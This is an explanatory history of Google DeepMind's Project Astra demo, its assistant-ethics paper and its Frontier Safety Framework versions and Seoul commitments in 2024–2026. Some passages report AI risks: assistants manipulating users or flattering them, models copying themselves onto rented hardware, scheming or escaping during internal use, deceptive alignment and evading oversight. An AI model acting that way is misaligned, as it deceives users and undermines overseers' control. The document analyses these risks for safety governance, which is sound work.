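# Google DeepMind, April to June 2024: the first Frontier Safety Framework and Project Astra

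## Google DeepMind in spring 2024 and the Project Astra demonstration

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial-intelligence laboratory and develops its Gemini models. In the second quarter of 2024 it presented Project Astra, a prototype assistant that watches its surroundings through a camera and talks about them. Three days later it published its first Frontier Safety Framework, a procedure for detecting dangerous capabilities in its most capable models and responding to them. In the same weeks Google made safety promises to governments, and some of the laboratory's staff asked for an end to its military contracts. The company's promises were largely voluntary, and they can now be compared with more than two years of its later conduct.

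The main events were these:

- 8 May: Google DeepMind publishes AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.
- 14 May: at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, it shows Project Astra and announces Gemma 2, a family of models for anyone to download.
- 16 May: nearly 200 DeepMind employees, in a letter of this date, ask the company to drop its military customers.
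- 17 May: the first Frontier Safety Framework appears.
- 21–22 May: governments and companies meet at the AI Seoul Summit, where Google and 15 other companies accept a set of voluntary safety commitments.
- Late June: Google releases Gemma 2.

### The laboratory and its models

In spring 2024, Google DeepMind was about a year old. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, had created it on 20 April 2023 by merging DeepMind, the London company that Demis Hassabis co-founded, with Google Brain, a team inside Google Research. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as a move to keep Google from falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis, who took charge of the new unit, also wrote of a need for "greater speed" in a note that Google DeepMind (2023) published on the day of the merger. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, serving both Google DeepMind and Google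 Research. His first project was a series of powerful multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text.

Under the 2023 arrangement, work on responsible AI stayed in Google Research, which reported to James Manyika. In *Building for our AI future*, a memo to staff, Pichai announced that Google Research's Responsible AI teams would move into Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", along with all the teams in Research that built models. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to a central Trust and Safety group. The memo went out on 18 April 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup* (2024). The argument for the move is that specialists who sit beside the engineers see a model's problems earlier. The concern is that they then answer to the same chief executive as the people who have to ship the model,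 and Pichai did not say how the teams would remain independent. The overlap grew in October, when the team behind the Gemini app also joined Google DeepMind, giving the laboratory a consumer product to run (AI News, 2024).

The Gemini models came out in December 2023 in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano. By May 2024, the improved Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens (fragments of words, or equivalent pieces of image and sound) at once, and Google was offering two million to a waitlist of developers. The strongest Gemini models were frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of what any model could do at the time. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller dataset, to change how it behaves. An evaluation is a test of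 what a model can do or tends to do.

An AI agent is a system that takes actions over several steps to pursue a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Agents were the theme of I/O that year. According to Constellation Research's *Google I/O 2024*, Pichai described them as systems with reasoning, planning and memory that can think several steps ahead.

### What the video showed

In *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*, Hassabis (2024) explained that Astra stands for "advanced seeing and talking responsive agent". Most people first saw it in a short video in which a woman walks around an office with her phone's camera on and asks questions aloud. According to the Wired report reproduced in Slashdot's *Project Astra Is Google's 'Multimodal' Answer to the New ChatGPT*, Astra identifies a computer speaker and answers questions about its parts, then reads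 the code on a monitor and explains it. Quartz noted that it responds with wordplay when she shows it a container of crayons. When she points the phone out of the window, Astra names the neighbourhood as King's Cross in London, where the laboratory has its headquarters.

Then she asks where she left her glasses. Astra says they are on a desk, next to a red apple, though they are no longer in view. Nobody had mentioned the glasses earlier in the video, as the Digital Trends reporter pointed out, so Astra could not have been following an instruction to look out for them. She puts on the glasses, a prototype with its own camera, and continues the conversation through them. When she looks at a drawing of two cats and a box with a question mark, Astra answers "Schrodinger's Cat", a moment that Android Central's *My only Google I/O excitement was a two-second glimpse* singled out.

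On its *Project Astra* page, Google DeepMind stated that it had filmed the demonstration in two continuous takes in real time, one on a Pixel phone and one on the glasses. Google had reason to be explicit about the filming. When it launched Gemini in December 2023, its vice-president Sissie Hsiao praised the model's multimodal abilities as the "most visually stunning", as Fortune (2023) reported. Google also released a video in which Gemini seemed to respond by voice to live footage, but later acknowledged that it had prompted the model with still images and text and had cut the waiting times. Google's demonstrations still drew suspicion in May, when one viewer complained in a post carried by DailyAI that another I/O demonstration, of the note-taking tool NotebookLM, ran faster than real time and that Google had hidden this in tiny print. A continuous take rules out the methods used in the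 December video, but Google could still have rehearsed the Astra demonstration or chosen the best of many takes.

### How the assistant worked

Hassabis said the hard part was speed. A model that understands video is of little use in conversation if it takes many seconds to process the footage each time someone speaks. Google described a three-step solution.

1. The system encodes video frames continuously. Encoding turns a picture into numbers that a model can process, and Astra does this as the frames come in, before anyone has asked anything.
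2. It combines the video and the speech into a single timeline of events, so that what the user said and what the camera saw stand in order.
3. It caches this record, which means that it keeps the processed result ready for fast retrieval.

The lost glasses example shows the purpose of each step. As the phone passes the desk, the system encodes the frames showing the glasses and the apple and places them on the timeline. The user's question is later added to the same timeline. The model can then find the answer in the cached record without reprocessing the old footage, even though the glasses are no longer in view. "Memory" here means a stored record of the session. Nothing in Google's account suggests that the model's weights change during the session.

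Google did not say how many frames per second the system encoded, or in what form the cache held them. That December, Praveen Srinivasan, a co-lead of the project, told a visiting reporter from MIT Technology Review that the team had once hired a cocktail expert to teach them to mix drinks and had trained its initial model on the recordings. In the same article, *Google’s new Project Astra could be generative AI’s killer app*, Bodhisattwa Majumder, who works on multimodal models at the Allen Institute for AI, said, "We absolutely don't know how Google is doing it." The three steps are therefore best read as Google's own outline, which fits what Astra did but which outsiders could not check.

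### What visitors to the conference found

Hassabis promised only that "some of these capabilities" would come to Google products such as the Gemini app "later this year". Jones (2024), in *Google unveils Project Astra chatbot tech and brings ‘AI overview’ to search*, kept close to his wording, but MIT Technology Review's *Google’s Astra is its first AI-for-everything agent* went further and reported that Astra itself would launch in 2024. Google staff at the event, however, said that Astra was a prototype and that there was no plan to put it on glasses in that form. The public could not use any of this on 14 May, but developers could try Gemini 1.5 Pro and the lighter 1.5 Flash in preview, and people at the conference could queue for a few minutes with Astra.

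Phil Berne, who visited the demonstration three times for TechRadar's *Hands-on with Google's Project Astra*, found a large camera pointing down at a desk, a set of toys and fake food that Google insisted visitors use, and a four-minute limit. A Google representative asked him not to be "adversarial". Gizmodo listed four modes: storytelling, a drawing game, alliteration and free conversation. Astra worked within these limits. When Berne drew a sun and said that the centre should be black, Astra answered "solar eclipse". It also kept up when he added a second crab and a villainous lizard to a story in the style of Hemingway.

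In the most useful test, which Google had not scripted, one of the two reporters behind Engadget's *Google Project Astra hands-on* used Astra on a Pixel 8 Pro, and it recalled where he had put his sunglasses. So the memory feature that had made the video famous did exist, at least over a short span. The memory lasted for one session of a few minutes, everything ran through Google's servers, and the researchers told Engadget that each additional object in memory risked slowing the replies. The other reporter thought that most of what she saw was comparable to what Meta already sold in its smart glasses. Berne disagreed because Astra took account of motion and context, but he added that Astra filled a room while Meta's glasses ran on a one-watt processor.

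On 13 May, the day before the Astra demonstration, OpenAI had shown GPT-4o, a model that also talks with users about what a phone's camera sees. Xataka On's *We Tried Out Project Astra* described Google's replies as less fluid than those in OpenAI's demonstrations, though this compares a live trial on a noisy conference floor with OpenAI's own presentation. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that Google's announcement was an attempt to keep up, and that early release would give Google data on how over a billion people use its models.

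### The laboratory's own warnings

Less than four weeks before the demonstration, researchers from the same laboratory had described what could go wrong with products of this kind in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024). The paper has 57 authors, most of them at Google. It defines such an assistant as an agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. Astra met this definition only in part in May 2024, because it talked far more than it acted. The paper consists of argument and literature review, with no experiments on Astra. A summary for the company's website, *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024), called the work one of the company's largest ethics foresight projects.

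Discussions of AI alignment often ask whether a system does what one person, or people in general, want. Gabriel and colleagues instead consider four parties, namely the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They call an assistant misaligned when it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. It might manipulate the user for the developer's benefit, help the user to dominate other people, or restrict the user too far for the sake of a collective goal such as national security. Failures that help nobody, such as a breakdown that hurts the user, also count as misalignment. The scheme is incomplete as a test for a product that is about to ship, because it depends on what counts as disproportionate. Gabriel and colleagues would settle that using principles that come out of fair public deliberation, but they concede that in practice developers often choose the principles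 privately.

Any assistant with a camera poses a problem for bystanders, who are part of "society" and never agreed to anything. *Don't View Google's Project Astra Through Rose Colored Glasses* (2024), published by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights a week after I/O, mainly criticized Google, Apple and Meta for having no way to protect people who wander into the field of view. At the conference, Berne had asked what Google would do with a search warrant for Astra's data. Astra remembers only a few minutes, which makes this less of a concern, but the footage still goes to Google.

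"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" distinguishes competence trust, a user's belief that the assistant can do the job, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives. Either can be misplaced. For example, a user may misplace alignment trust by treating the assistant as a friend that books holidays to suit her, when it is designed to steer her to airlines and hotels that have paid for access. The paper cites evidence that socially warm behaviour in a machine raises people's emotional trust and can even make up for poor reliability, although most such studies took place in controlled settings. This finding is relevant to Astra because Google was advertising a wider range of intonation as an improvement, and the reporter who tried a later version for MIT Technology Review reported feeling "a bit bad" for having confused an app.

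The authors argue that an AI assistant can manipulate its user without having bad intentions. If it knows a great deal about the user, it can exploit a weakness because doing so serves the goal its developer gave it. Their hypothetical example is a fitness assistant that claims to optimise for health but also optimises for time spent in the app. Disclosing only some of its aims does not solve the problem, because partial disclosure can itself mislead. Gabriel described a milder form of the problem in Axios' *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges* (2024), saying that an agent may give people advice they like instead of good advice.

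*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* proposes remedies in the design of the assistant, the practices of the company and outside governance. The company practices include internal testing by teams that operate independently of the people building the assistants, which conflicts somewhat with the reorganisation of the day before. The paper also casts doubt on whether such practices are enough, arguing that a company's internal processes "may lack real teeth" because breaking a commitment has few consequences, while signing one improves a reputation at once. Within five weeks Google had published one voluntary framework and signed up to another. The MIT AI Risk Repository includes the paper in its catalogue of risk frameworks, in an entry from February 2026.

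### From prototype to product

Google rebuilt Astra on its next model in December 2024. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Hassabis (2024) listed up to ten minutes of memory within a session, some recall of past conversations, mixed-language dialogue, response times close to those of human conversation, and the use of Google Search, Lens and Maps. Users could delete their sessions. "Trusted testers" used Astra through an Android app or, for a small group, prototype glasses. Axios' *Hands on with Project Astra, Google's see-all assistant* (2024) described the same arrangement.

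MIT Technology Review's reporter saw this version in London and found a "gulf between polished promo and live demo". Astra twice greeted its product manager in Mandarin, and it missed two of the spices in a curry recipe until she told it to look again. A few spoken words corrected it each time. Nothing in that session matched the lost-glasses demonstration, so Engadget's account of the sunglasses is better evidence for that ability. The MIT AI Agent Index's *Astra* entry lists the system as not deployed, with a waitlist from 11 December.

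Project Astra's capabilities reached the public through Gemini Live, the conversational mode of Google's Gemini app, which launched in August 2024 as a voice service. Live camera and screen sharing followed in 2025, first for paying customers and, within weeks, free for all Android users, as TechRadar reported. Hassabis had promised only "some" capabilities for 2024, so the voice service arguably kept his word, but the camera feature people remembered from the video came later than most of them had been led to expect.

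At I/O in May 2025, Google extended the approach with Search Live, a new feature that let people ask questions about what their phone's camera showed, and said it was building glasses with partners (*Project Astra comes to Google Search, Gemini, and developers*). Google's *Watch how our Android XR glasses work with Gemini* (2025) showed a pair with a camera, microphones, speakers and an optional display in the lens. Astra itself remained a "testing ground", as Pierce (2025) called it in *Google’s ‘universal AI assistant’ prototype can now do stuff for you*.

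Project Astra still had that role in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* page at that time described a research prototype used by a limited number of trusted testers, and credited it with features that had since moved into Gemini Live. The prototype had come much closer to the ethics paper's definition of an assistant. It could start a conversation unasked, remember a user's preferences, carry one conversation from phone to glasses, and use Gmail, Calendar and the phone's interface to complete tasks. Google was also developing a version for blind and low-vision people with Aira, a company whose human interpreters describe customers' surroundings to them. A professional watched live while that version described the room to testers.

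## How the first Frontier Safety Framework worked

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its seven-page *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. The framework is narrower than the previous month's ethics paper, which covered how an assistant should treat its user and everyone else. It concerns future models capable enough to help someone cause severe harm, for example through a biological attack or a cyberattack on national infrastructure. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) said these risks were beyond the reach of the models of the time and aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025.

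Anthropic and OpenAI had already published similar plans. Under such a plan, a lab decides in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous, tests for them as models grow, and has safeguards ready in time. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, stressed that Google's plan had to cover a large company with many products built on such models, whereas its rivals' plans covered little more than a chatbot and a service for developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, counted this breadth in Google's favour, pointing out that OpenAI shared its models with Microsoft, which was not bound by OpenAI's plan.

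### The seven Critical Capability Levels

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a threshold at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm unless its developer adds safeguards. To find these thresholds, Google DeepMind identified the main ways a model could cause harm in a high-risk domain, then worked out the smallest set of capabilities it would need to do so. In biosecurity, for example, a model could help an amateur who wants to cause harm but lacks the knowledge. It reaches the threshold when it can supply enough of that knowledge. A trained biologist would need different help, so there is a separate threshold for experts, which concerns new threats rather than known ones.

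| Domain | CCL | What a model at this level could do | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run further copies of itself on rented hardware | Its activity could grow without running short of resources, and would be hard to contain |
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Significantly help a non-expert to develop known biological threats, compared with other means | Lack of knowledge keeps many such threats out of amateurs' reach |
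| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Significantly help someone with a doctorate or more to develop new threats that could cause a severe incident | Very few existing agents could do harm on an exceptional scale, and a model could add to them |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security | Automation makes such attacks cheaper and allows them at scale |
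| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure | Such attacks otherwise take considerable expertise and effort |
| Machine-learning research | Machine Learning R&D level 1 | Significantly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Malicious groups could use it to build advanced AI of their own |
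| Machine-learning research | Machine Learning R&D level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour | Anyone with enough computing power could soon reach capabilities beyond the other CCLs |

When Google DeepMind assessed whether a model had reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it counted any capability the model would gain from reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning or scaffolding (software that connects a model to tools and lets it work through many steps). A model could therefore reach a CCL even if the version on sale had no such tools.

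Three of the seven definitions, the two for biosecurity and the first for machine-learning research, depend on a judgement about what counts as "significantly" helping someone or speeding up research. The machine-learning definition gives a figure, but only as an example. The day after publication, Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety plans, complained that Google DeepMind had not explained how it would turn the definitions into tests. In *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, Stein-Perlman (2024) still thought the domains were well chosen and the definitions were right about what matters in each. Mowshowitz welcomed the separate domain for machine-learning research but regretted that the framework left out persuasion, which Google DeepMind had already tested for in Gemini 1.5. A reader replied under his post that persuasion was much less likely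 than the listed capabilities to enable extreme harm in the next few years. The framework also left out chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, although Google DeepMind was already testing for them and named them as candidates for a later version.

Both critics found the thresholds high. Stein-Perlman thought that six of the seven capabilities would be a very big deal in ordinary terms, and about four of them a big deal for humanity's survival. Mowshowitz called autonomy level 1 "a five alarm fire" and noted that OpenAI classed a similar ability as "critical", the rating at which OpenAI would stop training. He placed cyber autonomy lower, between OpenAI's "medium" and "high". A high threshold is less worrying if the company starts preparing long before a model reaches it. Stein-Perlman conceded that nobody could call the thresholds too high without knowing which safeguards went with them.

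### When the tests run

Google DeepMind planned to use early warning evaluations to detect when a model was approaching a CCL. These tests were designed so that a model would pass them some distance before the threshold, measured in effective compute. Effective compute uses scaling laws, the observed regularities in how models improve with more training, to combine computing power, data, model size and better algorithms into one number. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

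Under the safety buffer set out in a footnote, staff should be confident that a model will pass the warning tests before it comes within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL. To see why the buffer has to be this large, suppose that a CCL lies at 20 units of effective compute and the company tests at 1, 6 and 36 units. The buffer then calls for a test that a model can pass by 20/6, or about 3.3 units, so the model would pass it when tested at 6 units. The next round of testing, at 36 units, would come after the model had reached the CCL.

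| Effective compute when tested | Warning test passable from 3.3 units | Warning test passable only from 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No warning | No warning |
| 6 | Warning, with the CCL still ahead at 20 | No warning |
| 36 | Warning already given | Warning, but the model has passed the CCL |

A buffer equal to the testing interval guarantees a warning wherever the CCL lies. If the CCL is at C and tests come at every sixfold increase in effective compute, the last test before C must fall between C/6 and C, and a model in that range passes the warning test. The time left to react varies a great deal, however, and can be almost none. With a CCL at 37 units, a model can pass the warning test from about 6.2 units. It fails at 6 units and passes at 36, when effective compute can grow by less than 3 per cent before reaching the threshold. Staff could leave more time by making the tests easier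 than the minimum, but this would cause more false alarms.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) had left more room between the warning and the threshold. Anthropic committed to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so the warning would come at two-thirds (4/6) of the threshold's effective compute at the latest. That left room for at least a further 1.5-fold increase, which Anthropic said would let it continue training safely while the evaluations ran. It also tested every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred, but set no fixed buffer.

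Mowshowitz considered Google's sixfold interval "at best pushing it". He also doubted that OpenAI would test as often as it had written, because outside estimates implied up to eight rounds of testing between GPT-4 and GPT-5. He was more concerned that all three companies assumed capabilities grow smoothly as training increases. If a model gains an ability suddenly, it can pass both the warning test and the CCL between two rounds, and a wider interval makes this more likely. The framework uses a buffer to address this, but to set it, staff have to estimate where a CCL lies before any model has reached that level. Mowshowitz also saw no reason why testing every three months during fine-tuning should reliably catch problems, though he thought it far better than not testing.

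Stein-Perlman also found no provision for testing models already in use, whose abilities can improve as people find better prompts and scaffolding. A senior DeepMind staff member replied under his post that the three-month rule covered deployed models and apologised for "poor wording".

### The research behind the tests

The framework includes a plan to write warning tests but no tests. Its starting point was *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published in March 2024. According to Dragan and colleagues, the paper's tests focus on autonomous agents built from language models. Shah and colleagues reported that the team ran them on Gemini 1.0 for the paper and later on Gemini 1.5.

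Phuong and colleagues also explored how an early warning system might work. They described ways to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. A pass-or-fail score cannot show this, because a model that gets stuck on the last step scores the same as one that cannot begin. They had a team of expert forecasters predict future capabilities, which bears on how much time a company has to prepare.

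Shah and colleagues called this the broadest suite of dangerous-capability tests published so far, and they judged the Gemini 1.5 results "sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence". Google DeepMind was assessing its own model, however, and the conclusion depends on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and Google DeepMind said it was still working on elicitation. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, wrote that the framework gave little technical detail about the tests and that it was unclear whether the technology existed to make the plan succeed.

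### Security and deployment levels

When a model reaches the thresholds in the warning tests, Google DeepMind writes a response plan using the framework's two scales of safeguards. One scale covers security mitigations, which are meant to prevent the theft of model weights, because a thief could remove any safeguard that the developer trained into the model.

| Security level | Main measures | Approximate RAND level |
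|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Normal industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication and basic access control | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the weights of the most valuable models, and a record of each model's origin that nobody can forge | 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the weights alone, except where the business needs it | 3 to 4 |
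| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers reach the weights only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | Humans generally cannot reach the weights at all, and dedicated hardware protects them during training and use | 5 |

The last column refers to a scale by the research organisation RAND. The framework cites RAND's 2023 interim report. The final report (RAND, 2024) defines level 3 as security that can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and level 5 is meant to withstand even their top-priority operations.

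Stein-Perlman had assumed that Google was already at about level 2 or 3 of its own scale, so he was disappointed to find that its current level was 0. He also disliked that some employees could access the weights alone until level 4. The DeepMind staff member answered that the table left out many measures because Google already took them, such as advanced red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a programme against insider threats. Both belong to RAND's level 3, so "level 0" understates Google's security, although outsiders could not tell by how much.

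Deployment mitigations limit the misuse of a deployed model's dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind called its list of these mitigations illustrative, because dangerous capabilities are often closely related to beneficial ones and the right safeguard depends on the product.

- **Level 0** consists of safety fine-tuning and filters against general misuse.
- **Level 1** adds the industry's usual safeguards against the specific capability, including detection of misuse, with periodic red-teaming.
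- **Level 2** requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough for its setting. The company sets a target for how robust the safeguards must be, and releases the model only after a red team has shown that they meet it. It also monitors large-scale use inside the company.
- **Level 3** requires high confidence that nobody can access the capability at all. Google DeepMind described the technical means for this as an open research problem.

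### If the warning comes before the safeguards

Google DeepMind recognized that a model might reach the warning tests' thresholds before suitable safeguards were ready. In that case, it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise warning test for the CCL in question. These measures were meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that the company deployed no model at a CCL without appropriate deployment mitigations. Security had to be in place earlier because thieves can steal a model before its release.

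The "or" gives Google more freedom than a promise to halt, which is how Mowshowitz read this passage. In the invented example, staff could respond to the warning at 6 units by writing a sharper test and continue training towards 20, as long as the new test showed that the CCL was still some way off. That may be reasonable, because the first test is easy by design. Anthropic also allowed itself to replace a test that proved too cautious. But if its security measures were not ready, it committed to pause training while it investigated, and to update its policy before resuming. Under OpenAI's risk ratings, the company would not deploy a model that still rated "high" after safeguards, or continue to develop one that still rated "critical".

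Google's version also left open what "appropriate" meant, because it tied no CCL to any security or deployment level. The scales were numbered independently, so cyber enablement level 1 did not imply security level 1. If a model had triggered the cyber enablement warning in the summer of 2024, the framework would not have specified whether its weights needed security level 2 or level 4. The company would have decided afterwards, taking into account the test results, the model's intended use setting and, as Dragan and colleagues put it, the overall balance of benefits and risks. They warned that strong safeguards could slow innovation and reduce access.

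Google DeepMind acknowledged the gap and intended to match CCLs with safeguards as it understood the risks better. Shah and colleagues later called this work a high priority, and Google DeepMind (2025) recommended security levels for the CCLs in an update the following February.

### Aims instead of commitments

Stein-Perlman's main objection was that the framework did not bind Google to anything, in part because it lacked such links. He noted that the text often uses "aim" and never "commit". The testing plans seemed reasonable to him, and he thought it useful for a company to describe its intentions, but he wanted Google to state separately what it would definitely do. He thought it could at least have committed to regular tests.

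The DeepMind staff member replied that the company preferred to try the framework first, because the science was young and good practice would change. The staff member was glad that Google's leaders thought carefully about which commitments they were willing to make. Shah and colleagues also acknowledged that the framework contained no commitments, but argued that what matters is whether the work gets done, and cited the Gemini 1.5 tests.

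OpenAI's conduct lends this argument some support. Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of breaking a very public promise of computing power for safety research, and wrote that a framework is worth nothing if the company doesn't follow it. A cautious promise is better than a broken one, but a company that has only stated an aim can skip a round of tests without breaking its word. Google DeepMind's ethics paper had warned a month earlier that even firm commitments may be hard to enforce. Mowshowitz agreed with Stein-Perlman that the framework was weak and unambitious, but thanked Google DeepMind for publishing it, since critics can improve a plan only if they can read it.

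### Misaligned models and use inside the company

Version 1.0 covers people misusing a model and leaves misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against human interests on their own, to future work. Even the autonomy threshold, which describes a model that copies itself onto rented machines, is listed under misuse. The DeepMind staff member explained that deliberate misuse had seemed likely to appear first.

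Mowshowitz also expected misalignment to be some way off, but with less confidence, and he wanted Google to start checking for it immediately. He suspected the wording reflected a belief that models are aligned unless something specific goes wrong, while he thought misalignment was the likely default. Anthropic and OpenAI had gone a little further in their written policies. Anthropic named autonomous models as a possible source of catastrophe even if nobody intends misuse. OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that models at its "critical" level would not begin critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to.

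The same disagreement extended to the meaning of "deployment". The DeepMind staff member confirmed that it meant release outside the company, and pointed out that deployment level 2 includes some protection against misuse by insiders. Stein-Perlman was more worried about a model that schemes and escapes while the laboratory is using it to develop other AI. This omission matters for the two machine-learning research CCLs, because a laboratory would probably use a model with those abilities for its own research first. The staff member agreed that these CCLs would require thought about internal use.

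### Publication and outside checks

Google DeepMind did not commit to publishing test results or announcing that a model had reached a warning threshold. It was "exploring" internal policies on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies", which it did not name, and ways to involve independent third parties. Anthropic had committed to sharing evaluation results publicly after deployment where possible. OpenAI had promised a regularly updated scorecard of risk ratings and independent audits of the evaluations behind it.

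The companies' disclosures did not match their written commitments. Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI released GPT-4o in the week the framework was published without sharing its scorecard. Google DeepMind had made no commitment to share such results, but it had reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, and Shah and colleagues claimed that it was "setting the bar on transparency". Further reporting depended on Google choosing to continue. Stein-Perlman suspected that the company had rushed the framework out before the AI Seoul Summit, which began four days later, and he had heard that its safety team had better and more detailed plans.

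## The Seoul commitments and how the framework was applied afterwards

On 21 May 2024, four days after publishing the framework, Google accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, as did fifteen other organisations. These included its main American rivals (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) and companies from other countries, such as Samsung, Mistral AI in France and Zhipu.ai in China. The British and South Korean governments announced the list, and Britain added more signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025.

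### What the companies accepted

The only commitment with a deadline was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes.

- Outcome 1 is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. They undertake to assess a model's risks across its life, including before deployment (I), and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it (II). They also explain how safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds (III), set out what they will do if a model meets or passes one (IV), and keep investing in their ability to do all this (V).
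- Outcome 2 is accountability. Companies keep to the first five undertakings, and assign the roles and resources to do so (VI).
- Outcome 3 is transparency. Companies publish how they are carrying out the rest (VII) and explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models and their framework (VIII).

In Undertaking IV, the strongest of the commitments, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. Google signed the document four days after Stein-Perlman complained that its own framework never used the word "commit".

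The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides for no inspector or penalties. Each company sets its own risk thresholds and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and it may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Separately, the companies affirmed a list of good practices, including testing by outside red teams and public reporting of their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.

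In a separate statement on 22 May, government ministers agreed to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks. This agreement was between states and did not place any new commitments on Google.

### Version 1.0 against the undertakings

Google had already published version 1.0, a framework about severe risks, when it accepted the commitments, so it met the deadline early. However, version 1.0 did not fully cover the individual undertakings.

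| Undertaking | What version 1.0 contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| II: thresholds | Seven CCLs, with reasons for each and warning tests to show when a model was getting close. It did not define when a risk would become intolerable | Partly met |
| III: safeguards tied to thresholds | Two scales of safeguards, with no CCL assigned to a level on either | Partly met |
| IV: procedure when a model passes a threshold | A response plan, and a pause or "additional protocols" if safeguards were not ready. No promise to stop if safeguards proved impossible | Partly met |
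| VII: public reporting | No commitment to publish test results or to announce that a model had reached a warning threshold | Left open |
| VIII: outside involvement | Google DeepMind was "exploring" how to involve third parties | Left open |

Timing explains some of this, since Google DeepMind wrote the framework before the final text of the commitments was public and had until February 2025 to revise it. But a CCL also has a different purpose from the Seoul threshold for intolerable risk. It marks the point at which a model needs extra safeguards, not the point at which the company should not go ahead. A company can define its CCLs carefully without ever settling when a risk would be intolerable.

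### What versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1 changed

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, six days before the French summit opened. It recommended a security level for each CCL, filling the gap that Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz had both found most frustrating, and used RAND's scale instead of Google's own. It also added an exploratory section on deceptive alignment, the danger that a model deliberately works against human control while appearing to cooperate. Version 1.0 had left misaligned models to future work. The new section relied on thresholds for "instrumental reasoning", which were meant to show when a model had become able to scheme.

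Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a CCL for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Mowshowitz had asked for something similar sixteen months earlier, when he regretted that the framework left out persuasion. The other main change was to safety cases, which Google already reviewed before launching a model that had reached a CCL. It now extended this practice to large internal deployments of models at the CCLs for machine-learning research. This addressed much of Stein-Perlman's worry about a model scheming while its own developer uses it, but only for models advanced enough to reach those CCLs.

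Google DeepMind partly extended the framework to weaker models in version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below the CCLs and mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second level when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically, including from its own internal use, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning if it judges the risk unacceptable.

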